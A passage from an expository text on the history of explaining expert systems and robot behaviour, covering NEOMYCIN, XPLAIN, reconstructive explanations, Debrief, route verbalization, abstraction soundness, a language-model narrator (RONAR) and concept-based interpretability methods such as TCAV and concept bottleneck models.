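A metarule's action can also start another task, which may start another, so the program has a stack of unfinished tasks with the most general at the bottom and the current one on top. It also keeps what Hasling and colleagues call an audit trail, which records each task, what it was about, the metarule that started it, and any questions and answers that followed.

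This stack makes the strategic explanations possible. When a physician types WHY, NEOMYCIN reports the task that led to its question and the fact that made the metarule apply. Each further WHY moves one task down the stack, towards the overall purpose of the consultation. Early in the consultation Mary reports a headache, a stiff neck and nausea, and the program asks how severe the headache is. The table shows what the physician learns by typing WHY three times.

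| | What NEOMYCIN is trying to do | Why this step applies |
|---|---|---|
| First WHY | Characterise the new information and develop the list of possible diagnoses | Severity is a characterising feature of headache |
| Second WHY | Consider recent findings thoroughly | The headache is a new finding, and the program must characterise it before using it in the diagnosis |
| Third WHY | Gather identifying information, such as the main complaint | The user has to state the problem |

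Where MYCIN would have answered with a rule about diseases, NEOMYCIN describes a stage in a diagnosis, so a student could follow the same procedure with a different patient.

HOW uses the same structure in the other direction. In an example from Hasling and colleagues, a physician asks how the program is deciding whether Mary has tuberculosis. The program lists the rules it has applied, which concern a risk factor, neurological signs and weakened defences, then the biopsy result it is asking about and what it will do next. WHY gives the reason for a step by reporting the condition of a metarule, while HOW reports the metarule's action, which is what the program did.

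### The same answer, concrete and abstract

NEOMYCIN could explain its strategy in two forms. The default was concrete and referred to the patient. For the question about Mary's headache, the program explained that it was trying to characterise what it had just learned, and that severity is a characterising feature of headache. A physician could also ask for the abstract form, which left out Mary and headaches and gave only the general principle that the program can ask for something that would characterise the finding it is considering.

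The concrete and abstract answers both come from the same metarule. The program stores an English translation of the metarule with gaps for the finding and the feature. It fills the gaps from the audit trail for a concrete answer and with general terms for an abstract one.

*Abstract Explanations of Strategy in a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, 1983) recommends the abstract form for teaching and for explaining by analogy. Most physicians in the middle of a case would presumably want the concrete form, which can also include the principle. In Hasling and colleagues' example of the kind of answer they were aiming for, the program explains that it is asking whether the patient takes any medication because it needs to find out about penicillin, and that it asks general questions before specific ones when it can.

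However, an abstract explanation is not necessarily easier to understand. Both versions are conceptual explanations, but the one that uses "finding" and "characterising feature" is further from the details of the case than the one that uses "headache" and "severity", and its concepts are less familiar to physicians.

NEOMYCIN's explanations were faithful for the same reason as MYCIN's, since the tasks and metarules it reported were the ones directing the consultation. The explanations had gaps wherever the programmers had left a decision in ordinary code. They closed two of these gaps by rewriting MYCIN's procedures for acquiring data and applying rules as tasks and metarules. The program could then report, for instance, that it was asking a question because its rules had failed to provide the answer. This was accurate, but Hasling and colleagues found it uninformative for most users and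 thought the explanation should move on to a higher task. Even a complete record of a strategy therefore needs editing to be a good explanation.

NEOMYCIN also could not justify its strategy. It could report that it asked general questions before specific ones, but not why that was sensible or why a task's metarules came in a particular order. Hasling and colleagues left both justifications for later work. They mention trials, without giving numbers, in which people needed to understand the medical concepts before they could appreciate the strategic explanations. Controlled tests of strategic explanations on users came later.

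### XPLAIN and the reasons behind the code

NEOMYCIN could explain to a physician why a question came up at a certain point, but it did much less to show that the medical rules were right. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) addressed that problem with a program that gives advice on digitalis, a drug that strengthens and steadies the heartbeat but is poisonous at doses not much above the useful ones.

In 1979 Swartout had asked medical students and fellows to use an earlier version of the adviser and say aloud any questions they had. Some asked about its methods, such as how it calculated the target amount of the drug in the body. Others wanted a justification. One person asked why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout, answering for the program, explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. Some people didn't understand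 the program's own questions. One was unsure whether a patient's kidney function counted as "stable" if it was abnormal but not changing.

The old adviser could answer questions about its method by translating its code into English. It could not justify its recommendations, because the code contained only the steps and not the reasons the programmer had considered while writing it. Swartout compares this to a cook who can bake a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder does.

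His solution was to have another program write the adviser and record how it did so. This automatic programmer used a domain model, which held medical facts such as how different conditions affect the heart, and domain principles, which held methods for reaching goals. It started from an abstract goal, applied the principles to the facts, and broke the goal into smaller ones until it had working code.

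In a simplified version of one such derivation, the adviser has to give digitalis without poisoning the patient, so it must allow for anything that makes the patient more sensitive to the drug. One principle is to lower the dose of a drug when the patient has a condition that adds to one of the drug's dangerous effects. According to the domain model, both digitalis and high blood calcium make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can fatally disturb the heart's rhythm. Combining the principle with these facts produces a line of code that checks the calcium level and reduces the dose if the level is high.

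The finished adviser needs only that line, but XPLAIN also keeps its derivation. When a physician asks why the program asks for the calcium level, it can therefore cite the shared danger to the heart. Because the principle applies to drugs in general, the automatic programmer can reuse it for another drug with a different domain model. Within the digitalis adviser, much of the model used to anticipate sensitivity was also used to detect poisoning.

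XPLAIN's justifications defend a step on medical grounds, as justifications in Miller's sense do, but they also give the actual reason the step is in the program. A manual written afterwards might give a different reason. XPLAIN's reasons can still be wrong, because the derivation depends on the facts and principles that went into it. If the domain model were wrong about calcium, XPLAIN would accurately report a bad reason, and a physician who knew better might notice the error.

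The method requires someone to write down the principles of a field well enough for a machine to write the program from them, which is much harder than writing the program by hand. Swartout used XPLAIN to rebuild major portions of the digitalis adviser. XPLAIN did not handle the third group of questions, from people confused about what the program was asking.

In a later review, Southwick divided expert systems' explanations into three types. Trace explanations report the steps of the reasoning, strategic explanations report the problem-solving method behind the steps, and deep explanations justify the reasoning using the subject's underlying theory. MYCIN gave trace explanations, NEOMYCIN added strategic ones, and XPLAIN provided deep ones. A physician who doubts a recommendation may need any of the three, depending on whether the doubt is about a fact in the case, the program's approach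 to the diagnosis, or the underlying medical theory.

### Building a new argument for the user

All three programs explained their behaviour using the structures that had produced it, which human experts often don't do. Clancey noticed that physicians work quickly from loose associations between symptoms and diseases, then use a causal argument to check that the diagnosis fits. For example, a physician who has diagnosed pneumonia as the source of an infection might then reason that the bacteria must have entered the blood from the lungs.

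He wrote a small program that explained MYCIN's 40 rules for bacterial meningitis in this way. It related each rule to the usual course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to some site, multiplies and causes symptoms. One rule links alcoholism to a bacterium normally found in the mouth and throat. The program explained that alcoholics tend to inhale secretions from the throat, which carries the organism into the lungs, and that their defences are weak. MYCIN itself had matched "alcoholic" to the name of a bacterium and attached a number, without any reasoning about throats or lungs.

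Wick and Thompson turned this idea into a general method in *Reconstructive Expert System Explanation* (1992). They argued that traces suited the engineers who maintained expert systems better than the people who used them, and that explaining a result was a separate problem that might require knowledge the expert system never used. Their explanation program takes the conclusion, the facts of the case and some of the expert system's reasoning. It then searches its own knowledge of the subject for a convincing path from the facts to the conclusion. The designers can set how closely this path must follow the original reasoning.

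A reconstructed explanation can be much clearer than a record of the expert system's actual reasoning. The system may try dozens of rules that don't help and find the decisive fact by chance halfway through. The explanation can leave out the unsuccessful rules, begin with the most important evidence, and add causal links that the rules skipped. The designers can also improve the explanations without changing the expert system, or have the system work in whatever way is most efficient.

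The new argument may not be the program's reason for its conclusion. MYCIN had another rule that pointed to the same throat bacterium in patients whose spleen had been removed. Suppose an alcoholic patient has also had his spleen removed, and the program's conclusion rests almost entirely on that operation. An explanation about inhaled secretions would be true of the patient and medically sound, but it would not be the program's reason. If the physician then learned that the record of the operation belonged to someone else, he could not tell from the explanation that the diagnosis was now in doubt.

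A reconstruction can also hide a faulty rule. If an expert system reaches a correct diagnosis through a bad rule, a capable explanation program will find a good argument for the diagnosis, and nobody will look at the rule until it produces a wrong answer. Separating the explanation program from the expert system might occasionally help, because failure to find a respectable argument for a conclusion would be a warning sign, but a program with broad medical knowledge will rarely fail to find one.

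Langley's standard of genuine insight would exclude reconstructed explanations. That seems too strict for a physician who only wants to know whether the advice makes medical sense, since a sound independent argument is good evidence that it does. But it is the right standard for anyone deciding whether to keep relying on the program. A system can serve both needs by keeping the original trace and labeling the reconstruction as an argument for the conclusion, not a report of how the program reached it.

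### What physicians wanted

MYCIN's designers had assumed from early on that physicians would not accept advice without explanations. Teach and Shortliffe tested this assumption in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* with a questionnaire answered by 146 physicians. Of these, 85 had registered for a course on medical computing at Stanford in August 1980. The other 61 were faculty members or affiliated local physicians who did not attend, and they made up 41 per cent of the 149 invited from that group.

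The physicians rated 15 statements about what a computer consultant should be able to do, from −2 to +2. The ability to explain its decisions about diagnosis and treatment ranked first, with an average of 1.42. Being portable and flexible enough to use at any time and place ranked second, at 1.14. Physicians cared much less about perfection. The statement that a system should never make an incorrect diagnosis averaged −0.45, and that it should never make an error in planning treatment, −0.25. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject even a very accurate system if it gave dogmatic advice.

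After the course, the average rating across all 15 demands rose from 0.44 to 0.72, though only half the participants returned the second questionnaire. The relative importance of the demands did not change, so learning more about what computers could do did not make explanation seem less important.

The sample came from around one university, and more than half of the physicians had chosen to attend a course on the subject. Teach and Shortliffe admit that they cannot generalise with certainty to physicians across the country, though they see no reason to expect markedly different results. More importantly, the physicians were rating descriptions of imaginary systems. People can want explanations and then ignore them during a busy clinic, or follow advice more readily because it comes with an explanation, even if they don't read it closely.

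The statement that physicians rated so highly also didn't specify what kind of explanation the system should give. MYCIN's rules, NEOMYCIN's strategies and XPLAIN's justifications would all have satisfied it. A separate statement, that a system should simulate physicians' thought processes, scored a moderate 0.64, which gives a little support to explaining strategies that physicians would recognise. Teach and Shortliffe also recommended adapting explanations to the user's background, and by then the Stanford group had built a prototype that adjusted the detail to the physician's expertise.

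They also recommended that a system justify its advice in terms physicians find understandable and persuasive. A reconstructed explanation could meet both conditions and still give the wrong reason for the advice. The questionnaire had no question about how much physicians would mind this.

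## Turning a robot's log into an account at a chosen level

MYCIN's trace was already largely in medical language, but a robot's log consists mostly of positions, speeds and sensor readings, so a program has to translate it before a supervisor can use it. The designers choose what the robot records and which words the program may use to describe it, and a bad choice of either can make the explanation false.

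### Debriefing simulated pilots and soldiers

Some of the earliest agents that answered questions after a mission took part in military simulations. *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994) describes Debrief, a program that explained the decisions of an artificial fighter pilot. After a simulated flight, the user chose a type of question from a menu and pointed to the event it concerned.

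Debrief kept no complete trace. The pilot program applied more than 6,000 rules in a typical run, and Debrief stored only several hundred memories of it. Whenever the pilot made a decision that the designers had marked as worth explaining, Debrief recorded the decision and everything that had changed in the pilot's picture of the situation since the previous record. To find the reasons for a decision, it ran the decision again:

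1. It rebuilt the situation from memory and disconnected the pilot program from the simulator, so that nothing it did would count.
2. It ran the pilot program on this copy to confirm that the program would make the same decision.
3. It removed one fact from the copy and ran the program again. If the decision changed, the fact was one of the reasons, and Debrief noted what the pilot would have done instead.
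4. If the fact concerned something complex, such as another aircraft, Debrief repeated the test for each of its properties.

In one mission, the pilot began using its weapons against a hostile aircraft. Debrief needed seven reruns to explain this: two to find that the aircraft mattered to the decision, and five to find which of its properties mattered. Among other reasons, it reported that the pilot had chosen a path for the interception and that the rules of engagement allowed it to fire. It added that the pilot would have flown closer in slightly different circumstances. When the user asked why the rules allowed firing, Debrief answered that the aircraft was known to be hostile, that the pilot had identified it electronically, and that a radar plane had confirmed the identification.

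Debrief, like Wick and Thompson's program, built its explanations after the decision, but it tested the program that had made the decision, whereas theirs searched separate knowledge for a good argument. Debrief's reasons are therefore much more likely to be the real ones, though it can still miss some. Johnson admits that it may overlook a decision that depended on something being absent, unless the programmers stored an explicit "unknown". Removing one fact at a time also fails when either of two facts would have been enough. If corridor A in the hospital was both too slow and closed to robots, the robot would still choose B after either fact alone was removed, so the test would count neither as a reason.

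Fighter pilots from the US Naval Reserve tried Debrief while it was under development. Johnson reports, without figures, that the explanations helped them judge whether the artificial pilot behaved properly. They often wanted to question the beliefs an explanation mentioned, so he added a type of question for that.

Ten years later, *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) described a simpler design for Full Spectrum Command, a training game for US Army officers. The player commands about 120 simulated soldiers, who break each order into smaller tasks. For instance, an order to clear a building becomes one task for the squad that secures the perimeter and another for the squads that go in.

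During a mission the game records every shot, every new unit or task, and every change to a unit or task. A mission lasts between 30 minutes and two hours and produces thousands or tens of thousands of records. Afterwards, the program marks nine types of key event on a timeline, such as casualties and the first contact with the enemy. The player can replay the mission, click on a soldier and choose from five questions about the platoon's mission, mission status, organisation, number of soldiers and ammunition. The program answers by filling in a sentence template from the records. For example, it might answer that the second platoon's mission is to clear a building, then list the mission's two steps.

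None of the five is a why-question. The game could not explain why soldiers should secure the perimeter before the assault, because its tasks contained the order of the steps but not the reason for it. MYCIN's rules also left out such reasons.

Early versions of the game also explained what squads and smaller teams were doing. Van Lent and colleagues removed those explanations, partly to keep players' attention on the platoons and partly because they exposed behaviour that departed from Army doctrine. The explanations about platoons could all be correct while the squads and teams still behaved wrongly. This may be acceptable in a training game, but someone supervising real robots would have lost the only explanations that showed the problem. The Army's evaluation of the game did not report on the explanations separately, so it does not show whether they helped.

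### Narrating a route at four levels

Debrief and Full Spectrum Command each had one vocabulary. *Verbalization*, which uses service robots at Carnegie Mellon University, lets the listener choose among four. The robot's map is a set of points, each with a building, a floor and two coordinates, joined by lines that have a length and a travel time. People have labelled many of the points with types such as office, kitchen or lift, and have listed the points that belong to each corridor or bridge.

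The table applies the four levels of abstraction to the hospital robot's trip along corridor B, with invented coordinates.

| Level | Vocabulary | The hospital robot's trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Points on the map | I went from (2, 5) to (42, 5) to (42, 28), main building, ground floor. |
| 2 | Angles, distances and times | I went straight for 40 metres, turned 90 degrees left and went straight for 23 metres. |
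| 3 | Turns and straight stretches | I went straight, turned left and went straight. |
| 4 | Landmarks | I took corridor B and reached the laboratory. |

The specificity setting has three values. A General Picture covers the whole trip in one statement, a Summary has one statement for each floor of each building, and a Detailed Narrative describes every stretch of the route. Locality can be the whole route, one building or floor, or the area within a fixed distance of a landmark. In later work, people can change the settings in conversation, or the robot infers them from information about the listener.

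The algorithm takes the route, the map and the three settings, and works in this order:

1. It chooses the vocabulary for the level of abstraction.
2. It labels the route with the matching information from the map, such as distances for Level 2 or room names for Level 4.
3. It discards the parts of the route outside the chosen locality.
4. It divides what remains into segments according to the specificity.
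5. It fills in a sentence template for each segment.
6. It joins the sentences with "then".

*Verbalization* applies these steps twice to a robot's route from office 3201 on the third floor to office 7416 on the seventh. A researcher wants a Detailed Narrative of the whole route at Level 4. The algorithm labels the points with landmarks, keeps every point, and merges neighbouring points that have the same label, which leaves seven segments. The robot then reports that it started at office 3201, went along the 3200 corridor, rode the lift to the seventh floor, crossed the bridge, passed the kitchen, went along the 7400 corridor and arrived at office 7416.

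Someone who walked with the robot wants to know only how far they went on the seventh floor. The settings are now Level 2, the seventh floor and General Picture. The algorithm adds distances to the route, drops the third floor, combines what remains of the route into one segment and produces the sentence "I traveled 56.18 meters and took 75 seconds on the 7th floor."

These two narrations differ in all three settings. If the companion changed only the abstraction, to Level 4, the answer would be something like "I went from the lift to office 7416". That would be about as short but would leave out the distance the companion had asked for, so the numbers answer that question better.

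To test the algorithm, the researchers generated 12 random routes on one floor and 12 across several floors, then narrated each with all 36 combinations of settings, producing 864 texts. Detailed Narratives averaged between 55 and 104 words, depending on the level of abstraction, Summaries between 14 and 21, and General Pictures between 10 and 18. Summaries and General Pictures are similar in length because they are identical for single-floor routes. Among these shorter texts, those at Level 4 were longer than those at Levels 2 and 3 because naming landmarks takes more words than giving a distance. Most Level 4 texts contained no numbers, apart from the office numbers in Detailed Narratives.

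The test measured only how the text varied. Nobody read the narrations to find out where the robot had been, so the test provides no evidence that an office worker understands Level 4 better than Level 2, though that seems likely.

The algorithm also gives no reasons. *Verbalization of Service Robot Experience as Explanations in Language* (Selvaraj, 2017) distinguishes describing a route ("via the Fifth Avenue") from explaining it ("because it was the shortest path"). Even at Level 4, the nurse would learn that the robot took corridor B but not that the other corridor was crowded. To include that reason, the robot would have to record the options it rejected, and it would need words for crowds and deadlines as well as places.

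Selvaraj also points out that people cannot label a new map by hand every time a robot moves to a large new building. He trained a neural network to recognise from a camera image which floor the robot had reached by lift, and it made no mistakes on a newly collected set of test images. Such a network saves labelling work, but if it mislabelled a floor, the robot's narration would report the wrong floor as confidently as the right one.

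### When an abstract account is correct

A template guarantees only that a sentence matches the label on the map or in the log. Someone still has to make sure the label means what the supervisor will take it to mean. In *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories*, Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance (2024) use a logic for describing actions and their effects to work out what this requires.

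The method starts with two theories of the same agent. The detailed theory states what the agent's basic actions are, when it can perform them and what they change. The abstract theory does the same in a client's or manager's vocabulary. A refinement mapping connects the two by translating each abstract action into a small program of detailed actions that carries it out, and each abstract fact into the detailed condition under which it holds.

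In their example, an agent has to bring shipment 123 from a warehouse to a café. The abstract plan has three steps.

| Abstract action | Detailed actions |
|---|---|
| Take route A from the warehouse to junction L2 | Take road a to L1, then road b to L2 |
| Take route C from L2 to the café | Take road f to L4, then road g to the café |
| Deliver the shipment | Unload it, then get a signature |

The abstract fact "delivered" corresponds to the detailed condition "unloaded and signed for". In symbols, with $m$ for the mapping and $x$ for a shipment:

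$$m(\mathit{deliver}(x)) = \mathit{unload}(x);\ \mathit{getSignature}(x)$$

$$m(\mathit{Delivered}(x)) = \mathit{Unloaded}(x) \wedge \mathit{Signed}(x)$$

An abstraction is sound if everything the abstract theory implies is also true in detail. For example, if the abstract theory implies that the agent can carry out the three steps and that the shipment will then be delivered, the agent must be able to carry out some sequence of taking roads, unloading and signing that ends with the shipment unloaded and signed for. An abstraction is complete if the abstract theory implies everything that the detailed theory implies about abstract actions and facts.

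For the formal definition, let $\mathcal{D}_h$ be the abstract (high-level) theory and $\mathcal{D}_l$ the detailed (low-level) one, together with the rules of the language in which the small programs are written. A model of a theory is one way the world could be if the theory is true. $M_h \sim_m M_l$ means that an abstract model and a detailed model match. The same abstract facts hold in both at the start, an abstract action is possible in one exactly when its program can run in the other, and the two still match afterwards. With $\mathrm{Mod}(\mathcal{D})$ for the set of all models of a theory $\mathcal{D}$, $\forall$ for "for every" and $\exists$ for "there is", the definitions are:

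- The abstraction is sound if each detailed model has an abstract partner that matches it: $\forall M_l \in \mathrm{Mod}(\mathcal{D}_l)\ \exists M_h \in \mathrm{Mod}(\mathcal{D}_h):\ M_h \sim_m M_l$.
- It is complete if each abstract model has a detailed partner that matches it: $\forall M_h \in \mathrm{Mod}(\mathcal{D}_h)\ \exists M_l \in \mathrm{Mod}(\mathcal{D}_l):\ M_h \sim_m M_l$.

The guarantee that soundness gives follows from this. Write $\vec{\alpha}$ for a sequence of abstract actions, $\phi$ for an abstract condition and $S_0$ for the starting situation. If

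$$\mathcal{D}_h \models \mathit{Executable}(do(\vec{\alpha}, S_0)) \wedge \phi[do(\vec{\alpha}, S_0)]$$

then

$$\mathcal{D}_l \models \exists s.\ Do(m(\vec{\alpha}), S_0, s) \wedge m(\phi)[s]$$

The first line means the abstract theory guarantees that the agent can perform $\vec{\alpha}$ and that $\phi$ holds afterwards. The second means the detailed theory guarantees that the translated program can run from the start to some situation $s$ in which the translated condition holds. If the abstraction is complete, the second line implies the first.

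In the delivery example, the abstract theory is sound but incomplete. It forbids priority shipments on route B but doesn't specify whether shipment 123 is one. In the detailed theory, a shipment has priority if it is express or the weather is bad, and shipment 123 is express. So when the agent reaches L2, the abstract theory allows either route B or route C next, although the detailed theory rules out route B. A manager can rely on what such an account presents as certain, but an option it lists as possible may actually be impossible.

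An unsound abstraction is worse because it can make some statements false. Suppose the designers mapped "deliver" to unloading alone and left the meaning of "delivered" as it was. The agent unloads the shipment, nobody signs, and the agent drives off. When asked why it left, it says that it had delivered the shipment. Every step of that explanation is valid in the abstract theory, and the log contains the action the mapping requires, but the shipment was never delivered in the sense the manager understands.

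Designers can also cause errors by merging two concepts. Banihashemi and colleagues recall an old example in which Japanese cars are reliable and European cars are fast. If a program replaces both kinds with "foreign car", it can conclude that a European car is reliable. Similarly, if the hospital robot used "blocked" both for crowded corridors and for corridors closed for repairs, it might tell the nurse that a closed corridor will be free after visiting hours.

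Designers can check for such errors in advance by proving three things from the detailed theory. First, the abstract theory's starting facts must be true when translated into the detailed theory's terms. Second, after any earlier sequence of abstract actions, each abstract action must be possible exactly when its program can run. Third, each program must have the effects that the abstract theory gives the action. The faulty version of "deliver" would fail the third condition. A successful proof covers every run, so nobody has to check the explanations one by one.

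Explaining a log means using the mapping backwards, from detailed actions to the abstract action they carried out. This can be ambiguous. If one abstract action can be done by C or D, and another by D or E, a log that contains only D fits both. Banihashemi and colleagues give conditions that prevent this. Every abstract action must involve at least one detailed action, no sequence that carries out one abstract action may also carry out or begin another, and a finished sequence must not be extendable into a longer version of the same action. If the log shows road a and then road b, the only abstract account is that the agent took route A, which implies that the shipment is at L2.

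The proof shows only that the abstract account agrees with the detailed theory, so if a dirty sensor puts a false reading in the log, a sound abstraction will repeat the error. People also have to write both theories and the mapping by hand, which is realistic for a delivery procedure but much harder for a household robot that may meet any object in any position.

### Letting a language model write the account

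Language models remove most of that work because they can describe situations for which nobody has written a template. *I Can Tell What I Am Doing* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) presents RONAR, which uses a language model to narrate what a household robot is doing. RONAR draws on what the robot's cameras see, the state of its parts, and the progress of its plan. The designers also supply a description of the robot and its limits.

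RONAR first reduces the data to key events. It selects a frame when the robot moves to the next stage of its plan, or when enough movement has built up in the images and joints since the last selected frame. At the setting the researchers chose, this kept about 30 of the 1,018 frames in an average recording. In 62 per cent of cases, the selection included a frame within 1.5 seconds of the failure. In the rest, the language model had no data from the moment of failure.

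For each key event, RONAR writes three summaries. The first lists nearby objects with their distances and positions. The second gives the state of each robot part in numbers and in plain words, so a lift at 54.59 per cent of its height is also described as an arm raised about halfway. The third covers the plan, including which stages have succeeded or failed. A language model then turns the summaries into a narration, using its earlier narrations to avoid repetition.

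The user can choose from three modes. Alert mode mentions only what needs the user's attention. Info mode gives a few sentences without numbers or names of parts, and Debug mode includes everything. These modes combine abstraction with specificity, which the route narrator kept separate, so no mode gives a supervisor a short answer with one number in it.

The researchers recorded 70 runs of four chores, such as putting a cup in the sink, which included more than 70 failures. Experts judged how well RONAR and other systems predicted, located and explained the failures and recommended a way to recover. RONAR did better on almost all of these tasks. It explained failures about 11 per cent better than REFLECT, an earlier system for explaining robot failures, though REFLECT normally also uses sound and this robot had no microphone. It also did 11 per cent better than the same language model given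 the raw data without summaries. Translating the data in stages therefore seems to help the model as well as the reader.

In a study, 24 people each tried to work out when and why a robot had failed in four cases. They saw each failure through a different display: plain video, video with graphs of all the sensor readings, selected frames, or selected frames with RONAR's narration. Wang and colleagues report that people were fastest with the narration. They describe accuracy with the narration as the best of the four in one place and as similar to plain video in another, so the gain in speed is the clearer result. Adding the sensor graphs to the video did not make people more accurate. This is some evidence against giving supervisors raw data, at least when they have to find a fault quickly in a robot they don't know.

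In one failure, the robot's arm caught on a chair outside the camera's view. Most participants thought the robot couldn't find the sink. The narration described the arm as slightly extended while the robot turned quickly, and included a warning about an obstruction.

Wang and colleagues present RONAR as an aid to recovering from failures, but none of the participants had to get the robot working again. The only evidence on recovery is the experts' ratings of RONAR's recommendations. All the tests used one robot in one home. The two rounds of summarising also made the system slow.

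RONAR also has no refinement mapping. In the route narrator, "I passed the kitchen" can appear only if the route contains a point labelled as a kitchen, so an engineer can check every possible narration by checking the labels and templates. A language model has no such fixed link between a phrase and the data. It may use "opened" correctly in a hundred narrations and wrongly in the next, so someone has to compare each one with the log.

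Wang and colleagues give an example of this from a model that received images and raw data directly, one of the systems they compared with RONAR. The model reported that the robot had opened a microwave and cited two completed stages of the plan as evidence, but in those stages the robot had only driven to the microwave and detected it. RONAR correctly described the robot as still opening the door, but added that no other objects had been detected nearby, "ensuring a clear path". RONAR would have produced the same sentence if the detector had missed a chair. In the terms of the delivery example, RONAR had treated "clear path" as meaning "nothing detected", an unsound abstraction that nobody wrote down and nobody could have checked beforehand.

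RONAR used GPT-4o, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes of this kind, but a supervisor still can't tell from a lower error rate whether a particular sentence is wrong. Designers can recover part of the guarantee by using templates to generate the statements about what the robot did and the language model only to reword them. A program could then check that the reworded text still mentions the same actions and places, which is far easier than checking a free-form description against thousands of sensor readings.

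## Finding human concepts inside learned models

The programs that narrated routes and deliveries could use labels because people had named the rooms, corridors and actions in advance. Suppose the hospital replaces its robot's planner with a neural network trained on thousands of past deliveries. The network takes in camera images, a destination and a deadline, and chooses a corridor by multiplying and adding numbers in a series of layers. The numbers that a layer produces for a given input are its activations. A complete log of one decision would contain many thousands of them, none labeled "crowded" or "late". The network may well respond to crowds, but it has no stored goal or named concept that an explanation routine could read out.

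Engineers can build named concepts into the network before training it, or they can try to infer afterwards which concepts it has learned. Either way, a correspondence learned from examples replaces the hand-written refinement mapping in the delivery example. Nobody can prove such a correspondence correct, so someone has to measure how often it is wrong.

### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, developed a method for networks that already exist and that nobody wants to retrain. An analyst defines a concept by collecting examples of it and then tests whether the network's output is sensitive to it:

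1. The analyst collects pictures that show the concept, such as crowded corridors, and a set of random pictures.
2. The network processes both sets, and the analyst records the activations of one layer.
3. A linear classifier finds a flat boundary that separates the activations of the two sets. The arrow at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the concept, is the concept activation vector (CAV).
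4. The analyst takes pictures from a class that the network recognises and calculates, for each one, whether moving its activations slightly along the arrow would raise the network's score for that class.
5. The result is the share of pictures for which it would.

Write $f_l(x)$ for the activations of layer $l$ when the input is picture $x$, $h_{l,k}$ for the function that turns those activations into a score for class $k$, and $v_C^l$ for the CAV of concept $C$, scaled to length 1. The sensitivity in step 4 is a directional derivative:

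$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x) + \epsilon v_C^l) - h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C^l$$

The gradient $\nabla h_{l,k}$ lists how fast the class score rises or falls with each activation. If the analyst tests $n$ pictures from class $k$ and $n^{+}$ of them have a sensitivity above zero, the score in step 5 is

$$\mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{n^{+}}{n}$$

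In a small invented example, a network sorts pictures of corridors into "slow" and "fast" and has a layer with only two activations. Two crowded corridors produce the activations (4, 8) and (8, 5), and two random pictures produce (1, 4) and (5, 1). The boundary midway between the two pairs is the line $3a + 4b = 31.5$, where $a$ and $b$ are the two activations, so the CAV for "crowded" is (0.6, 0.8). The analyst then tests this CAV on four pictures of slow corridors.

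| Picture | Gradient of the "slow" score | Sensitivity to "crowded" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0 |
| 2 | (1, −0.5) | 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2 |
| 3 | (−1, 2) | −0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.0 |
| 4 | (1, −2) | 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −1.0 |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the score is 0.75. Picture 2 counts as much as picture 1, although its sensitivity is a tenth as large.

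Any set of pictures, even a random one, will produce a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with new random pictures, typically 500 times, and accept a concept only if its scores consistently differ from 0.5.

In tests of two widely used image classifiers, stripes mattered for recognising zebras and red for recognising fire engines. The concept "female" mattered for aprons, although nobody had trained the networks to recognise gender. For one class, 30 pictures of each concept from an image search were enough for the test.

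The researchers also examined a model that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, on a scale from 0 to 4. At level 1, a type of aneurysm that normally indicates a higher level had a relatively high score. This fitted a known fault, since the model often graded level 1 cases as level 2. The doctor who advised the researchers said she would like to tell the model to give the aneurysms less weight at level 1. The score gave her a conceptual explanation of a systematic error, but the method offers no way to correct the model.

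### Concept bottlenecks

A supervisor can correct a model through its concepts only if the model has to use them. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) divided a network into two parts. The first, $g$, predicts a set of named concepts from the input $x$, and the second, $f$, predicts the answer from those concepts alone, so the model's answer is $\hat{y} = f(g(x))$. One of their models predicts ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrow joint space, from a knee X-ray, and then uses them to predict the severity of arthritis. Another predicts 112 attributes, such as wing colour, from a photograph of a bird, and then uses them to pick one of 200 species.

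A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can overwrite the bone spur value, and the second part of the model recalculates the severity. She can also test a foil by changing "narrow joint space" to "normal" and checking whether the model still predicts severe arthritis.

Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing the model's concept values with the true ones from the dataset. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts cut the average error in predicted severity from more than 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. No radiologists took part, and the bird simulation assumed that people never misidentify an attribute, so real corrections would probably help less.

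Without corrections, the best bottleneck models were slightly more accurate than ordinary networks on knees (an error of 0.418 against 0.441) and slightly less accurate on birds (an error rate of 19.9 per cent against 17.5). The main drawback is that someone has to label the training examples with every concept.

Changing a concept in a model can have a different effect from changing it in the world. For example, if arthritis usually comes with swelling, a model may rely on swelling to predict it. Editing the model's "swelling" concept would then change the prediction, but reducing the patient's swelling would not cure the arthritis.

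The two parts of the model can also pass on information that the concepts' names do not cover, a problem known as leakage. It can arise when engineers train both parts together. Training then minimises a combined error, in which $L_Y$ is the error in the answer, $L_{C_j}$ is the error in the $j$-th concept, and the weight $\lambda$ determines how much the concepts count:

$$L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}(g_j(x), c_j)$$

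If $\lambda$ is small, the model can improve its answers by encoding extra information in the concept values. In the hospital, a network might learn to give "crowded" a value of 0.91 when people fill the corridor and 0.97 when beds do. The nurse would read both as "crowded", but the second part of the network could treat them differently. The explanation "because the corridor was crowded" would then leave out part of the reason. If she overwrote the value with 1, she would erase the information about beds, and the decision might get worse.

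Something like this may have happened in one of Koh and colleagues' knee models. With $\lambda$ at 0.01, its concept values matched the true concepts less well. Replacing them with the true values slightly increased the error, so a supervisor who trusted the concept names and corrected the values would have made the model's predictions slightly worse.

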